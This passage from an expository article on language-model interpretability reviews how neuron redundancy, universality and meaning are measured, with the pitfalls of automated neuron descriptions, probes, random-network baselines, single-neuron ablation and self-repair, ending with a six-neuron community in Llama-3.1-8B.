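None of these scores detects superposition. With independent features, the triangle code has an effective dimension of 2, the maximum for two neurons, even though it represents three features. On the dataset without the third feature, the effective dimension falls to 1.67.

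### How redundant were BERT and XLNet?

The best-known redundancy figures come from Dalvi, Sajjad and colleagues (2020), in *Analyzing Redundancy in Pretrained Transformer Models*. They ran about 44,000 tokens of text through two language models, BERT and XLNet, and measured the correlation between every pair of units in each model. They then grouped units using the distance 1 − |*r*|, where *r* is the correlation, and kept one random unit from each group. They trained simple classifiers on the remaining units for tasks such as labelling parts of speech and judging sentiment. On average, the classifiers lost no accuracy with 85% of BERT's units removed, or 92% of XLNet's.

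This is weaker evidence of copying than it sounds. The grouping threshold was a distance of 0.7, which lets units with correlations of around 0.3 into the same group, and a correlation of 0.3 leaves 91% of the variance unexplained. Dalvi and colleagues also removed units only from the classifiers' inputs and left the networks intact, so the experiment tests how much information a classifier needs rather than what the network needs to work. They also counted units that were irrelevant to a task as redundant for that task. Ten of 9,984 units were enough for a classifier on BERT to stay within 3% of full performance at spotting duplicate questions, but most of the other 9,974 presumably carried information about something else.

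These units were the 768 coordinates of BERT's hidden state at each of 13 levels, not hidden MLP units. At a stricter threshold, about 95% of the groups lay within one layer or two adjacent ones. Each layer adds to a running vector, so a coordinate should resemble itself one layer later even if no two MLP neurons are alike. The 85% figure is therefore a poor guide to the MLP neurons of current models.

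### Finding the same neuron in another network

Correlation can also be measured between neurons in separately trained networks. If a neuron fires on the same tokens as a neuron in a network trained from a different random start, it is probably not an accident. Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024) compared five copies of GPT2-medium that differed only in their random seed, over 100 million tokens, in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*. For each neuron in one copy, they found the most correlated neuron in each of the other four and averaged the four correlations. They then subtracted a baseline, the same average computed after mixing the neurons of each layer with a random rotation. The baseline is needed because even an arbitrary mixture of neurons will correlate somewhat with a given neuron.

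Of 98,304 neurons, 1,253 (1.3%) exceeded the baseline by more than 0.5. The share was similar in Pythia-160M but 4.16% in GPT2-small. Many of these "universal" neurons had clear meanings. Some fired on a single letter, one when the previous token contained a comma, and one in medical text.

Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that the cut-off of 0.5 is arbitrary, and the choice has a large effect. *Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (Nandan, Chou and colleagues, 2025) repeated the analysis on five copies of GPT2-small during training. Three quarters of the way through training, 11.3% of neurons passed at a cut-off of 0.4, 5.7% at 0.5 and 2.4% at 0.6. Over 80% of the neurons that were universal at one checkpoint were still universal at the next. The paper also reports that zeroing the universal neurons changed the model's predictions substantially, while zeroing all the others changed them very little.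 If so, GPT2-small barely uses about 95% of its neurons, which is surprising enough to need an independent check.

The newest measurements, in *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* (Dravid, Bahri and colleagues, 2026), cover much larger models, with up to 30 billion parameters. The paper matched neurons between models from different families (Pythia, GPT-2, OPT and Qwen2.5). Because these models split text into tokens differently, it averaged activations over stretches of text that began and ended at token boundaries in both models. Two neurons counted as a match when each was the other's most correlated partner. The number of matches grew as roughly the 0.5 to 0.7 power of the number of neurons. With an exponent of 0.6, a model with 50 times as many neurons has about 10 times as many matches, so the share of neurons with a match falls to about a fifth. Untrained networks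 had few matches and no such trend.

The rule requires no minimum correlation, so some matched pairs may be only loosely alike. Still, a matched neuron could be very precise. Dravid and colleagues used the activation of one such neuron in Pythia-6.9B to pick JavaScript functions out of a collection in several programming languages. That neuron alone scored 0.98 on F1, a measure of accuracy that runs from 0 to 1. An unmatched neuron that also fired on JavaScript scored 0.09, barely better than random selection at 0.06. Two chosen neurons don't establish a general difference, but the matched neurons in larger Pythia models also had output vectors that favoured a few tokens more sharply, while the average sharpness for unmatched neurons stayed near zero.

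Their explanation is that features compete for clean neurons. Suppose the importance of the *r*-th most important feature falls as 1/*r*^β, with β above 1, and the total cleanness available in a network is proportional to its number of neurons, *N*. If making a feature cleaner brings diminishing returns, the best allocation gives the feature at rank *r* a cleanness of (*r*₀/*r*)^β − 1 up to a cutoff rank *r*₀, and none beyond it. The total grows as *r*₀^β, so *r*₀ grows as *N*^(1/β). Exponents of 0.5 to 0.7 correspond to a β between about 1.4 and 2. However, the model assumes that the network has more features than neurons, so its fit to the data is not independent evidence of superposition.

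Two networks can represent the same things even when their neurons don't match. Suppose one network has separate neurons for French (*F*) and code (*C*), while a second has the rotated pair, *F* + *C* and *F* − *C*. Both carry exactly the same information, but if the features are independent and equally common, every correlation across the two networks has an absolute value of 0.71, so no neuron has a clear partner.

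### Distance from a bell curve

Sawmya, Kong and colleagues (2024), in *Wasserstein Distances, Neuronal Entanglement, and Sparsity*, proposed an entanglement score that can be computed from one neuron at a time. They record the neuron's weighted sum before the nonlinearity over many tokens and rescale the values to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. They then sort the values, compare each with the value at the same rank in a standard normal distribution, and average the gaps to get the Wasserstein distance. In Llama-2-7B, a typical neuron scored 0.050 and one they considered highly entangled scored 0.524.

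Their use of "entangled" differs from the usual one. They reason that when features crowd together, some neurons must give very different outputs for similar inputs, and they found that neurons with a high Wasserstein distance tend to do this. In *Negative Pre-activations Differentiate Syntax*, Kong, Ning and colleagues (2025) call this a "complementary case" to superposition, in which a single neuron separates closely related inputs and need not be shared by two features.

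A neuron that responds to only one feature can score very high. If a neuron gives one value on French text and another on everything else, and half the text is French, its distance from a bell curve is 0.54, slightly more than the highly entangled example in Llama-2-7B. If it detects something present in only 1% of inputs, the distance is about 0.85. But a neuron that adds up many small independent features will score near zero, because its output will be close to a bell curve by the central limit theorem. Gurnee and colleagues found a similar pattern in real models. Universal neurons, which usually had clear meanings, were strongly non-Gaussian, while other neurons typically had the skew and tail weight of a bell curve.

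A high score is poor evidence that a neuron mixes features, but good evidence that the neuron is important. Sawmya and colleagues set most of the weights to zero in the highest-scoring 3% of Llama-3-8B's neurons. Performance fell much more than when they did the same to a random 3% or to the neurons with the largest weights. Kong and colleagues found similar effects in Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen3 8B when they replaced negative inputs to the nonlinearity with zero in the top 1% of neurons in each layer. When they altered the lowest-scoring neurons instead, they had to change roughly 20% to 50% of them to damage the models' text prediction as much.

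### Moving together and doing the same work

Two neurons can fire on the same tokens and still do different things, because a neuron's effect also depends on its output vector. Gurnee and colleagues found neurons in the late layers of GPT2-medium that raise the probability of a group of tokens, such as years, and others that lower it. The suppressing neurons fire far more often when the next token is one of those they suppress. Both kinds therefore probably fire in many of the same places, but they push the prediction in opposite directions. Anyone who treated them as duplicates because of their activations would predict the wrong direction for the effect of removing one of them.

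Neurons can also serve the same function without their activations being positively correlated. Suppose one neuron responds to "Paris" in English text and another responds to it in French text, and both add the same vector to the residual stream. If each fires on 10% of tokens and they never fire together, their correlation is −0.11, and a search for correlated pairs would miss them. The clones that Doimo and colleagues found in wide image classifiers are another example.

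Near-duplicate neurons exist within a single model. Gurnee and colleagues found several neurons that fired on the same word and 105 that fired on the beginning-of-text token. But when they compared weights instead of activations, very few neurons were duplicates. They suggest that the similar neurons may form an ensemble, in which each neuron detects the same feature with different errors, or may agree on common features and differ on rare ones.

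Correlation is a poor way to tell these possibilities apart. If two neurons output 1 on the same 10% of tokens, and one of them also outputs 1 on a further 0.1% that contain a rare feature, their correlation is still 0.994. Losing one neuron from an ensemble would make the group slightly less accurate, but losing the only neuron in the pair that carries the rare feature would remove that feature entirely.

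## What goes wrong when a neuron is read by what makes it fire?

Correlations show which neurons fire together, but not what they respond to. To find that out, researchers usually collect the passages on which a neuron's activation is highest and look for something they have in common. A large model has too many neurons for people to read, so language models now do most of this work:

1. Run the network on a large body of text and record the neuron's activation on every token.
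2. Show the passages with the highest activations to a language model, which writes a short description, such as "days of the week".
3. Give only the description to a language model, which predicts the neuron's activation on each token of a set of passages.
4. Correlate the predictions with the real activations. The correlation is the description's score, and a perfect score is 1.

*Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills, Cammarata and colleagues, 2023) used GPT-4 to describe all 307,200 neurons of GPT-2 XL and to score the descriptions. According to OpenAI's announcement of the same title, over 1,000 descriptions scored at least 0.8, but the vast majority scored poorly. People wrote better descriptions than GPT-4 did, so some of the low scores are due to GPT-4's limits at describing neurons, and newer models should do better.

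Better writing won't fix every problem, because the procedure covers only what makes a neuron fire, not what the neuron then does. OpenAI gives the example of a neuron that fires on full stops. It might make a capital letter more likely next, or it might count sentences.

### A different dataset, a different description

Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, ran BERT on 624,712 sentences from four datasets and read the ten sentences that activated a unit most in each. For unit 221, the lists had little in common:

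| Dataset | Sentences with the highest activations |
|---|---|
| Questions from Quora | ask about the meaning of a song |
| Passages from Wikipedia | begin with a date and report an event |
| Novels | describe a character taking something out of a pocket, coat or briefcase |

Anyone who used only one of these datasets would have written a clear description that failed on the other two. Unit 221 was not unusual, since units had an average of 2.5 different patterns across the datasets. Pairs of annotators, who didn't know how the researchers had chosen each list, agreed that there was a pattern in 80% of the lists for units, compared with 14% of lists of random sentences. Lists for random directions in the same space had patterns just as often as lists for units.

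Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute the illusion mainly to the geometry of the space. Similar sentences lie close together, and each dataset occupies its own region. The sentences furthest along any direction therefore tend to be similar, whether or not the direction is meaningful. Unusual sentences also fill many of the top-ten lists. In the Quora data, a single question about a rap lyric was in the top ten for 56 of the 768 units.

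Some directions did have a stable meaning. The researchers counted how often common words appeared as a unit's activation rose. Within a single dataset, a word's frequency rose or fell steadily for 23–30% of the pairs of units and words. It did so in all four datasets for only 1.9% of pairs, though that is far more than chance would produce. These directions can't be identified from their top ten sentences alone.

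The units in this study were coordinates of BERT's final output vector. No nonlinearity acts on them individually, so it is unsurprising that they did no better than random directions. Neurons inside MLP blocks may well do better. But the choice of dataset can be misleading for any neuron. A neuron that fires on both French and code will look like a pure code detector in a dataset of English and code. Testing each description on several datasets takes little effort, but it only helps if one of them contains the missing feature.

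### What lies below the strongest activations

Even within one dataset, the strongest activations may be unrepresentative. Suppose 0.1% of passages are about chess and 1% are about tax, and a neuron outputs 10 on chess passages, 4 on tax passages and 0 on everything else. The top passages will all be about chess, so the description will be "chess", although ten of every eleven passages that activate the neuron are about tax.

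The score is unlikely to expose the mistake. Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) explain in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* that the GPT-2 XL scores came from only ten passages per neuron, the five with the highest activations and five random ones. There is a 95% chance that none of the five random passages is about tax, in which case "chess" gets a perfect score. If one is, the score falls only to about 0.97 (counting each passage as a single number).

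Real neurons also seem harder to describe at lower activations. In *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM*, Kopf, Feldhus and colleagues (2025) found that description quality stayed steady in the top quarter of the activation range they examined and declined below it.

One response is to give each range of activations its own meaning. Haider, Rizwan and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons Speak in Ranges*, report that a neuron's activations for each concept often form a bell curve that overlaps little with those for other concepts. In the example, values around 10 would mean chess and values around 4 would mean tax. When they intervened only on one concept's range, they damaged other concepts much less than when they masked the whole neuron.

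This method needs a list of concepts to look for, and it works only if those concepts activate the neuron to different degrees. It cannot distinguish French from code if the neuron outputs 1 on both. Even a small overlap in activations matters when one concept is much rarer than the other. If the chess and tax activations each had a standard deviation of 2, a cutoff at 7 would correctly classify 93% of the passages on each topic. But because tax is ten times as common, about 42% of the passages above the cutoff would still be about tax.

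### Stricter tests of the same descriptions

Huang and colleagues also tested 300 of the GPT-2 XL descriptions with scores of at least 0.8. For each description, they had GPT-3.5 list 20 words or phrases that fitted it and put them into sentences. They also searched a large corpus for text that activated the neuron and checked whether that text fitted the description. On average, the neurons fired on 64% of the examples that fitted their descriptions, and only 50% of the examples that activated them fitted the descriptions. In their examples, a neuron described as "days of the week" fired on "Wednesday" but not on "Thursday".

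They counted any activation above zero as firing, so weak activations may account for some of the errors. The original scores had almost no correlation with the new results, but they were all between 0.8 and 1, which left little room for one. Still, these were the best 0.6% of the descriptions, and an error rate this high would make them a poor basis for deciding which neurons to edit.

The second test was whether the neurons affected the model's answers as their descriptions suggested. For example, the researchers ran the model on "The capital of Canada is" but replaced some neurons' activations with those from the same sentence about another country. If those neurons carry the location, the model should name the other country's capital. On most tasks, neurons chosen by their descriptions worked no better than random ones. Neurons whose activations tracked the concept worked much better,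 so the model did have relevant neurons, but the descriptions were a poor guide to them. Even then, changing the answer took hundreds of neurons, and the researchers found no task where swapping a single neuron changed it.

### Writing several descriptions

If one description cannot cover a neuron, we can write several. Kopf and colleagues' method, PRISM, samples 1,000 passages from the top 1% of a neuron's activations, sorts them into five clusters by meaning, and has a language model describe each cluster. PRISM would fix the problem in the chess example, because nine-tenths of the top 1% of passages would be about tax. It would still miss a concept whose activations all fall below the top 1%.

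To score a description, another model writes ten texts that fit it. The score is the probability that one of these texts, chosen at random, activates the neuron more than a random ordinary text does, so chance level is 0.5. On GPT-2 XL, the best of each neuron's five descriptions scored 0.85 on average, compared with 0.64 for the single descriptions from GPT-4.

This comparison favours PRISM, since the best of five scores is high partly by luck. If all five descriptions were irrelevant and their scores varied only by chance, the best would still average about 0.61. The average over all five was 0.65, hardly better than the single description. On the newer Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, the best averaged 0.71 and the average over all five was 0.52, close to chance. So PRISM often finds at least one description that fits, along with several that don't. It also uses only positive activations, so it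 misses whatever a gated neuron does through negative ones.

*NeuronScope* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) lists every condition that might explain a neuron's strongest activations, splits the list into single conditions and groups similar ones. It then uses feedback to rewrite each group's description several times, checking each time how well the new version predicts the neuron's activations. Rewriting raised the average correlation between predicted and actual activations by about 0.05 to 0.10. In layer 5 of Llama-3.1-8B, it rose from 0.45 to 0.51, which still accounts for only about 26% of the variance.

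The system found about five concepts per neuron in Llama-3.1-8B, but only two or three in Gemma-2-2B and Qwen3-4B. The models may really differ, but the count also depends on how the system groups conditions. Rewriting never changes the count, so a concept missing from the first list stays missing.

### Reading the weights instead

An analyst can depend less on a dataset by reading a neuron's weights. Multiplying the neuron's output vector *w*_out by the matrix that the model uses to predict the next token gives each token in the vocabulary a score, which shows whether the neuron promotes or suppresses that token. If a neuron promotes one narrow concept, a few tokens should have extreme scores and the rest should be close to zero.

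Kurtosis measures this pattern. It is the average fourth power of the scores after rescaling them to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. A bell curve has a kurtosis of 3. If ten of 10,000 tokens score 1 and the rest score 0, the kurtosis is about 998.

A neuron with several meanings will have a blurrier set of scores. Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva (2026), in *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space*, therefore search for sharper directions close to the neuron's own weight vector *w*. Their method, ROTATE, looks for a direction *v* that minimises

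−λ log(1 + kurtosis of *v*'s token scores) + 1 − cos(*w*, *v*).

The first term rewards high kurtosis, the rest penalises distance from *w*, and λ sets the balance. After finding one direction, ROTATE masks the tokens that stand out in it and searches again, 50 times for each weight vector. It can process a neuron's input weights in the same way.

The test covered 100 neurons in each of two layers of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Gemma-2-2B-it. A direction passed if texts written to fit its description activated the neuron significantly more than neutral texts did. Depending on the layer, 46–71% of directions passed, compared with 17–25% for a random baseline. Complete neuron descriptions built from these directions won two to three times as many head-to-head comparisons as descriptions based on activations.

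ROTATE finds its directions without running the model on any text, but the descriptions relied partly on passages with high activations, so a narrow dataset could still distort them. The method also depends on how well the weights line up with the vocabulary. Its advantage over chance was largest in middle and late layers, and it may miss concepts that don't correspond to particular tokens.

### Probes and interchangeable neurons

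Analysts can also start with a feature and ask which neurons carry it. The usual method is to train a probe on labelled examples and rank the neurons by the size of their weights, but correlated neurons make this ranking unreliable. Suppose two neurons both output the same signal *s*. A probe with weights *w*₁ and *w*₂ computes

*w*₁*s* + *w*₂*s* = (*w*₁ + *w*₂)*s*.

Only the sum of the weights matters, so (1, 0), (0, 1), (0.5, 0.5) and even (3, −2) all predict equally well. Weights of (1, 0) make the first neuron look essential and the second useless, while (0, 1) does the reverse. Penalising the sum of the squared weights, a common practice, gives (0.5, 0.5). This splits the weight between copies, so if ten neurons carry copies of a strong signal, each may rank below a single neuron that carries a weaker one.

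Neurons that are near copies of each other cause a similar problem. In a linear regression on two neurons with correlation *r*, the variance of each estimated weight is 1/(1 − *r*²) times what it would be if they were uncorrelated, which is about 5 times for a correlation of 0.9 and 50 times for 0.99. The ranking of neurons by weight can therefore easily change with a new sample of text. A large weight also doesn't prove that a neuron carries the feature. If one neuron outputs *f* + *n*, where *f* is the feature and *n* is something unrelated, and another outputs only *n*, the best probe subtracts the second from the first, so the second gets as large a weight as the first.

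In *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models*, Antverg and Belinkov (2021) showed that a ranking can also look good just because the probe is good. They ranked the 768 coordinates of word vectors in multilingual BERT by how well they carried grammatical attributes such as tense and gender. They then gave the top coordinates to two types of probe. In about half of the 156 combinations of language, attribute and layer, one probe did better with random or deliberately bad coordinates than the other did with its own top choices.

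They also tested which coordinates the model uses. For gender in Spanish, they shifted the top-ranked coordinates of a word towards the average for the other gender, then checked whether the model predicted the same word in the other gender. The most effective ranking used no probe and ordered coordinates by the difference between their averages for the two genders. Shifting the top 50 coordinates in layer 2 changed only the gender in 37% of predictions, but caused some error in 49%. This ranking usually gave lower probe accuracy than the other rankings, so the best coordinates for a probe aren't necessarily the ones the model relies on. Because it considers each coordinate separately, two copies get the same rank instead of competing for weight.

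### Probes that can use only a few neurons

In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) limited each probe to *k* neurons and varied *k*. If a probe works as well with one neuron as with many, the feature may have a dedicated neuron. They looked for over 100 features in seven Pythia models, which ranged from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. For small values of *k*, they could use an algorithm that provably finds the best set of neurons for the training data, so a poor result could not be caused by ranking the neurons badly.

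In early layers, features such as the compound "social security" were spread over a few neurons, each of which also fired on many unrelated phrases. Judging by the weights, the first quarter of the MLP layers seemed to have much more superposition than the rest. In the middle layers, single neurons seemed to be dedicated to broader properties of the text, such as whether it was Python code. Larger models needed fewer neurons per feature on average, but the pattern varied. Some features gained a dedicated neuron, others split into narrower features, and many didn't change.

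Gurnee and colleagues warn that a probe can't prove that a neuron has only one meaning. The neuron that outputs *F* − *C*, for example, is 1 on French, −1 on code and 0 on other text. If no text in the dataset contains both French and code, a one-neuron probe picks out French perfectly, although the neuron also carries information about code. The result also depends on the negative examples. If an analyst looking for a "politician" neuron compares politicians' names with random words, the probe may find a neuron for people in general.

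Limiting a probe to a few neurons doesn't solve the problem of copies either. When two neurons carry the same signal, small chance variations in the sample determine which one a one-neuron probe selects. A two-neuron probe may leave out the second copy because that copy adds no new information. The selected neurons are therefore worth examining, but an analyst can't conclude that the others don't carry the feature.

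### Comparing with networks that have learned nothing

People and language models are good at finding patterns, so these methods need a baseline, such as the same analysis applied to a network with random weights. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia models and on randomised copies. Llama 3.1 70B then described a sample of the features and used the descriptions to predict where each feature would be active. In many settings, the predictions scored similarly for trained and random models, especially large ones.

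Features from random models tended to respond to a single token, while those from trained models became less tied to particular tokens in later layers. A random network still starts from the same vector each time a given token appears, and a unit that responds to one token is easy to describe. The experiment tested dictionary features, but neurons are scored by a closely related method, so a good score for a neuron may also reflect nothing the model has learned.

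*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) proposes a formal test based on this comparison. (The title refers to a 2009 demonstration in which researchers scanned a dead salmon and, because of a statistical error, found brain activity that seemed to predict human emotions.) An analyst measures how well an explanation fits the trained network, then repeats the whole analysis on *B* random networks. If the fit is at least as good for *m* of them, the p-value is (1 + *m*)/(1 + *B*). With 100 random networks, the smallest possible p-value is about 0.01.

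The test changes some familiar conclusions about probes. In BERT, probes for the sentiment of film reviews beat guessing at every layer, but none did significantly better than probes on random networks. For parts of speech, only probes on the middle layers did. The other layers also contain part-of-speech information, but much of it is already in the words and survives a pass through random layers.

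Passing this test rules out patterns that come only from the text and the network's architecture, but it doesn't help an analyst choose between two explanations that both pass. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives a minimal example, in which neurons A and B both copy an input that is either 0 or 1, and the output is 1 if either neuron is 1. An explanation that mentions only A predicts the output perfectly, as does one that mentions only B. Because the two neurons always agree, observing them can't show which of them the network uses. Setting A to 1 while the input is 0 changes the output to 1, and so does setting B to 1, so the network uses both.

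## What goes wrong when neurons are removed one at a time?

Researchers more often ablate an active neuron than switch on an inactive one. If neurons A and B both have activation 1, removing either one alone leaves the output at 1, so this test suggests that the network uses neither.

Two small examples show how removing one neuron at a time can be misleading. In the first, any one of three neurons is enough to make the output 1. In the second, two neurons must both be at 1 for the output to be 1. All the neurons are at 1 in both examples, so both outputs are 1.

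| | Redundancy: min(1, *n*₁ + *n*₂ + *n*₃) | Joint need: max(0, *n*₁ + *n*₂ − 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Loss from removing one neuron | 0 | 1 |
| Sum of the single losses | 0 | 2 |
| Loss from removing all of them | 1 | 1 |
| Gain from switching on one neuron alone | 1 | 0 |
| Activation × gradient, per neuron | 0 | 1 |
| Fair share, per neuron | 1/3 | 1/2 |

If three neurons are redundant, removing any one or even two of them changes nothing, so each looks useless. If two neurons are both needed, removing either one eliminates the whole output, so the individual losses add up to twice that output. Gradient-based attribution makes the same mistakes. A neuron's fair share of the credit, called its Shapley value, is the change it causes when the neurons are switched on one at a time, averaged over every possible order. Calculating it exactly for *n* neurons takes up to 2ⁿ measurements, one for each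 subset.

If removing a group of neurons together does more damage than the single removals add up to, the group is redundant, and if it does less, its members probably depend on one another. *Exhaustive Circuit Mapping of a Single-Cell Foundation Model Reveals Massive Redundancy* (2026) reports removing learned features from a biology model in groups of three. The combined effect was smaller than the sum of the single effects in 94.1% of cases and larger in 0.14%. The paper concludes that the model is highly redundant and has no parts that require each other. But a combined effect smaller than the sum is what results when features need each other, or when one feeds the next.

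Both patterns occur in GPT-2 small when it completes sentences such as "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to", where the right answer is "Mary". *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) tested each of the model's attention heads, which work in parallel within each attention block, in two ways. The first test removed a head by replacing its output with its output on a similar prompt where no name is repeated. The second ran that altered prompt and restored only that head's original output. For a head that copies the name, removal lowered the model's preference for the right name by 0.29, but restoration raised it by 2.58, measured as differences in logits, the scores that a model converts into probabilities. This resembles the redundancy example. Heads that detect the repeated name showed the opposite pattern, with a clear effect when removed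 and almost none when restored alone.

A head can be redundant with one head but needed together with another. *The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions* (2026) compares all 45 pairs among ten heads that work on this task. One head in layer 5 belonged to both the most redundant pair and the pair whose heads were most strongly needed together, so no single importance score could describe it.

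### When later layers compensate

In the redundancy example, all three neurons act at once. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (Mueller, 2024) distinguishes this from cases where a backup acts only if the main cause fails. Language models often seem to have such backups, because later layers partly make up for a removal, an effect researchers call self-repair.

In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) removed one layer at a time from a 7-billion-parameter language model as it completed 1,209 factual prompts. They compared each layer's direct contribution to the score of the model's top word with the drop in that score when the layer was removed. For attention layers in the middle of the network, changes in later layers offset about 70% of the loss. Another attention layer contributed more, and MLP blocks that normally lower the top word's score lowered it less. The model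 was trained without dropout, so exposure to missing parts during training can't explain this compensation.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, found the same effect in several model families when they removed single heads. The size of the effect varied widely from token to token, and sometimes the model did better without the head. In one of the two mechanisms they identified, a later neuron partly cancels what the head writes. Suppose a head adds 1 to the score of the right word, and a later neuron then subtracts 0.7. Without the head, the neuron has nothing to cancel, so the score falls by only 0.3.

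The second mechanism is a side effect of rescaling. Before predicting a word, the model divides the residual stream by a measure of its size. Removing a head usually makes the stream smaller, so rescaling amplifies what remains. If the right word has a score of 10 and the head contributes 0.5 to it, removing the head should lower the score to 9.5. A 2% amplification brings it back to 9.69, which hides over a third of the loss. Rushing and Nanda attribute possibly 30% of self-repair to this rescaling.

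They doubted that self-repair had a single explanation. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that it does, and that the cancelling neuron is the typical case. They studied four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters that had to judge whether statements were true. In each model, one or two neurons carried slightly more than half of the verdict. Instead of simply removing these core neurons, the researchers moved their activations in steps from the value on the original statement (a dose λ of +1) to the value on a version with the opposite truth value (λ = −1). The contribution of a typical later unit, *E*, followed a straight line:

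*E*(λ) = *own* + γλ

For example, with *own* = 1 and γ = −3, the unit works against the right verdict in the intact model (*E* = −2) and supports it when the core's signal is gone (*E* = +1). The unit responds to the core in the same way throughout, but to someone who compared only these two states, it would look as if a backup had switched on. The effect of a true backup would stay flat until the core's signal fell below some level, and then rise.

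Of the 81 later units, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of those opposed the core. Lines fitted to three doses also predicted the results at two intermediate doses fairly well. The units were chosen because their output vectors favoured or suppressed words for truth or falsity, so the result is good evidence about this kind of unit but doesn't rule out dormant backups elsewhere.

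The dose scale also shows a problem with setting neurons to zero. Suppose a neuron outputs 6 on a true statement and 2 on its false version. The neutral value is 4, halfway between them. Zero is twice as far from 4 as the "false" value is, so it is a dose of −2. Zeroing this neuron therefore sends the "false" signal at double strength instead of removing the signal.

Whatever the mechanism, an analyst who tests each part of an intact model can miss the parts that compensate. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) proves that such tests can fail to distinguish a dormant backup from a part that does nothing. In GPT-2 small, removing the three main attention heads that copy the name lowers the model's preference for the right name only from 2.57 to 2.29. Removing eight known backup heads as well does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the individual losses.

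Their method removes the main heads first and then measures how much the effect of every other head grows. It ranked a known backup above another head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method that tested only the intact model. But the analyst has to know what to remove first. In the redundancy example, removing one neuron first doesn't reveal the importance of the others, because each neuron shows an effect only after the other two are gone.

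### From single neurons to communities

If several neurons perform a function together, an analyst has to find the group before testing it. Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, found such groups in Llama-3.1-8B without deciding in advance which functions to look for. They used ten million prompts, mostly from educational web pages, Wikipedia and mathematical text.

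**Attribution.** For each prompt *x*, they scored every MLP neuron at the final token:

*a* = | *h* × ∂ log *p*(*ŷ* | *x*) / ∂*h* |

This score is again activation (*h*) times gradient, but without the sign, and *ŷ* is the word to which the model assigns the highest probability. They kept the five highest-scoring neurons in each of the first 30 layers, which is 150 out of 430,080. As a check, they looked for neurons that earlier research had linked to arithmetic. Depending on the type of question, the 40 highest-scoring neurons in the relevant layer included 61–93% of them.

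Shilov and colleagues then built a graph by linking neurons that made the shortlist on the same prompts. Raw counts would favour neurons that often make the list, so they used a z-score, which measures how many standard deviations a count is above the number expected by chance. Suppose two neurons each make the list on 10,000 of the ten million prompts. By chance, they should appear together on about 10, with a standard deviation of about 3, so a count of 60 has a z-score of about 16. If each makes the list on a million prompts, the expected count is 100,000, with a standard deviation of about 300, so 50 extra joint appearances give a z-score of only about 0.2. Shilov and colleagues kept links with a z-score of at least 8 and at least five joint appearances.

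The Leiden algorithm, a standard method for finding clusters in networks, divided the graph into groups, or communities. It looks for the division with the highest total of (z-score − γ) over all pairs in the same group, with unlinked pairs given a z-score of zero. A higher γ gives smaller, more tightly linked groups. The researchers ran the algorithm with six values of γ, pooled the results and kept groups of up to 128 neurons. They set aside 17 "always on" neurons, which made the shortlist on over 20% of prompts.

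**Tests.** Finally, they tested the communities on about ten million new prompts, using the KL divergence between the model's predictions before and after an ablation:

KL = Σ *p* log(*p*/*q*)

The sum runs over all possible next tokens, with probability *p* before the ablation and *q* after it. Identical predictions give zero. If the model was certain of a word and the ablation halves its probability, the divergence is about 0.7. If the probability falls to 82%, the divergence is about 0.2. To count as explaining a prompt, a community had to pass three tests within the same set of layers:

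- Setting the community's neurons to zero gives a divergence of at least 0.7, so the community is necessary.
- Setting all the MLP neurons in those layers to zero, except the always-on ones, also gives at least 0.7, so the layers matter.
- Setting all of them to zero except the community and the always-on neurons gives at most 0.2, so the community is sufficient within those layers.

Without the second test, any group in a layer that did nothing for the prompt would count as sufficient.

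### Six neurons for "an"

One community of six neurons, one in each of layers 2, 5, 8, 12, 13 and 14, makes the model follow "an" with a word that starts with a vowel sound. After "Diagnostic services play an", the model's top prediction is "essential", but removing the community changes it to "crucial".

On 8,000 random prompts that ended in "an", removing the six neurons gave a median divergence of 4.99. A word that the model was certain of would have to fall to a probability of 0.7% to produce a divergence that large. Removing six random neurons usually had almost no effect. When the researchers instead kept only the six neurons and four always-on ones, and set the rest of the 86,016 MLP neurons in those layers to zero, the median divergence was only 0.053.

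Removing all the neurons in their layers except the four always-on ones gave a median of 3.15, less damage than removing just the six neurons. Some of the other neurons therefore seem to push the model towards the wrong words once the community is gone. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found a similar effect in GPT-2 small. Removing all 144 attention heads lowered the preference for the right name by 3.68, less than the 4.75 from removing only the 26 heads known to work on the task.

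To see how the six neurons share the work, Shilov and colleagues tested all 64 subsets on 100 prompts that the community explained. Throughout this experiment, they left the other MLP neurons in the six layers at zero, apart from the always-on ones:

| Community neurons kept | Mean KL divergence |
|---|---|
| all six | 0.06 |
| any five | 0.06–0.07 |
| layers 5 and 14 only | 0.07 |
| layers 5 and 12 only | about 0.2 |
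| layer 14 only | 0.68 |
| all except layers 5 and 14 | 0.65 |
| all except layers 5, 12 and 14 | 2.20 |
| none | 4.56 |

The layer 14 neuron alone produces most of the community's effect, yet removing it from the full community changes almost nothing. Removing each of the six neurons individually raises the divergence by a total of about 0.1 at most, while removing all six together raises it by 4.5. An analyst who removed them one at a time would conclude that none of them matters. The other neurons in those layers were already at zero, so the remaining community neurons must compensate for a missing one, perhaps with help from later layers.

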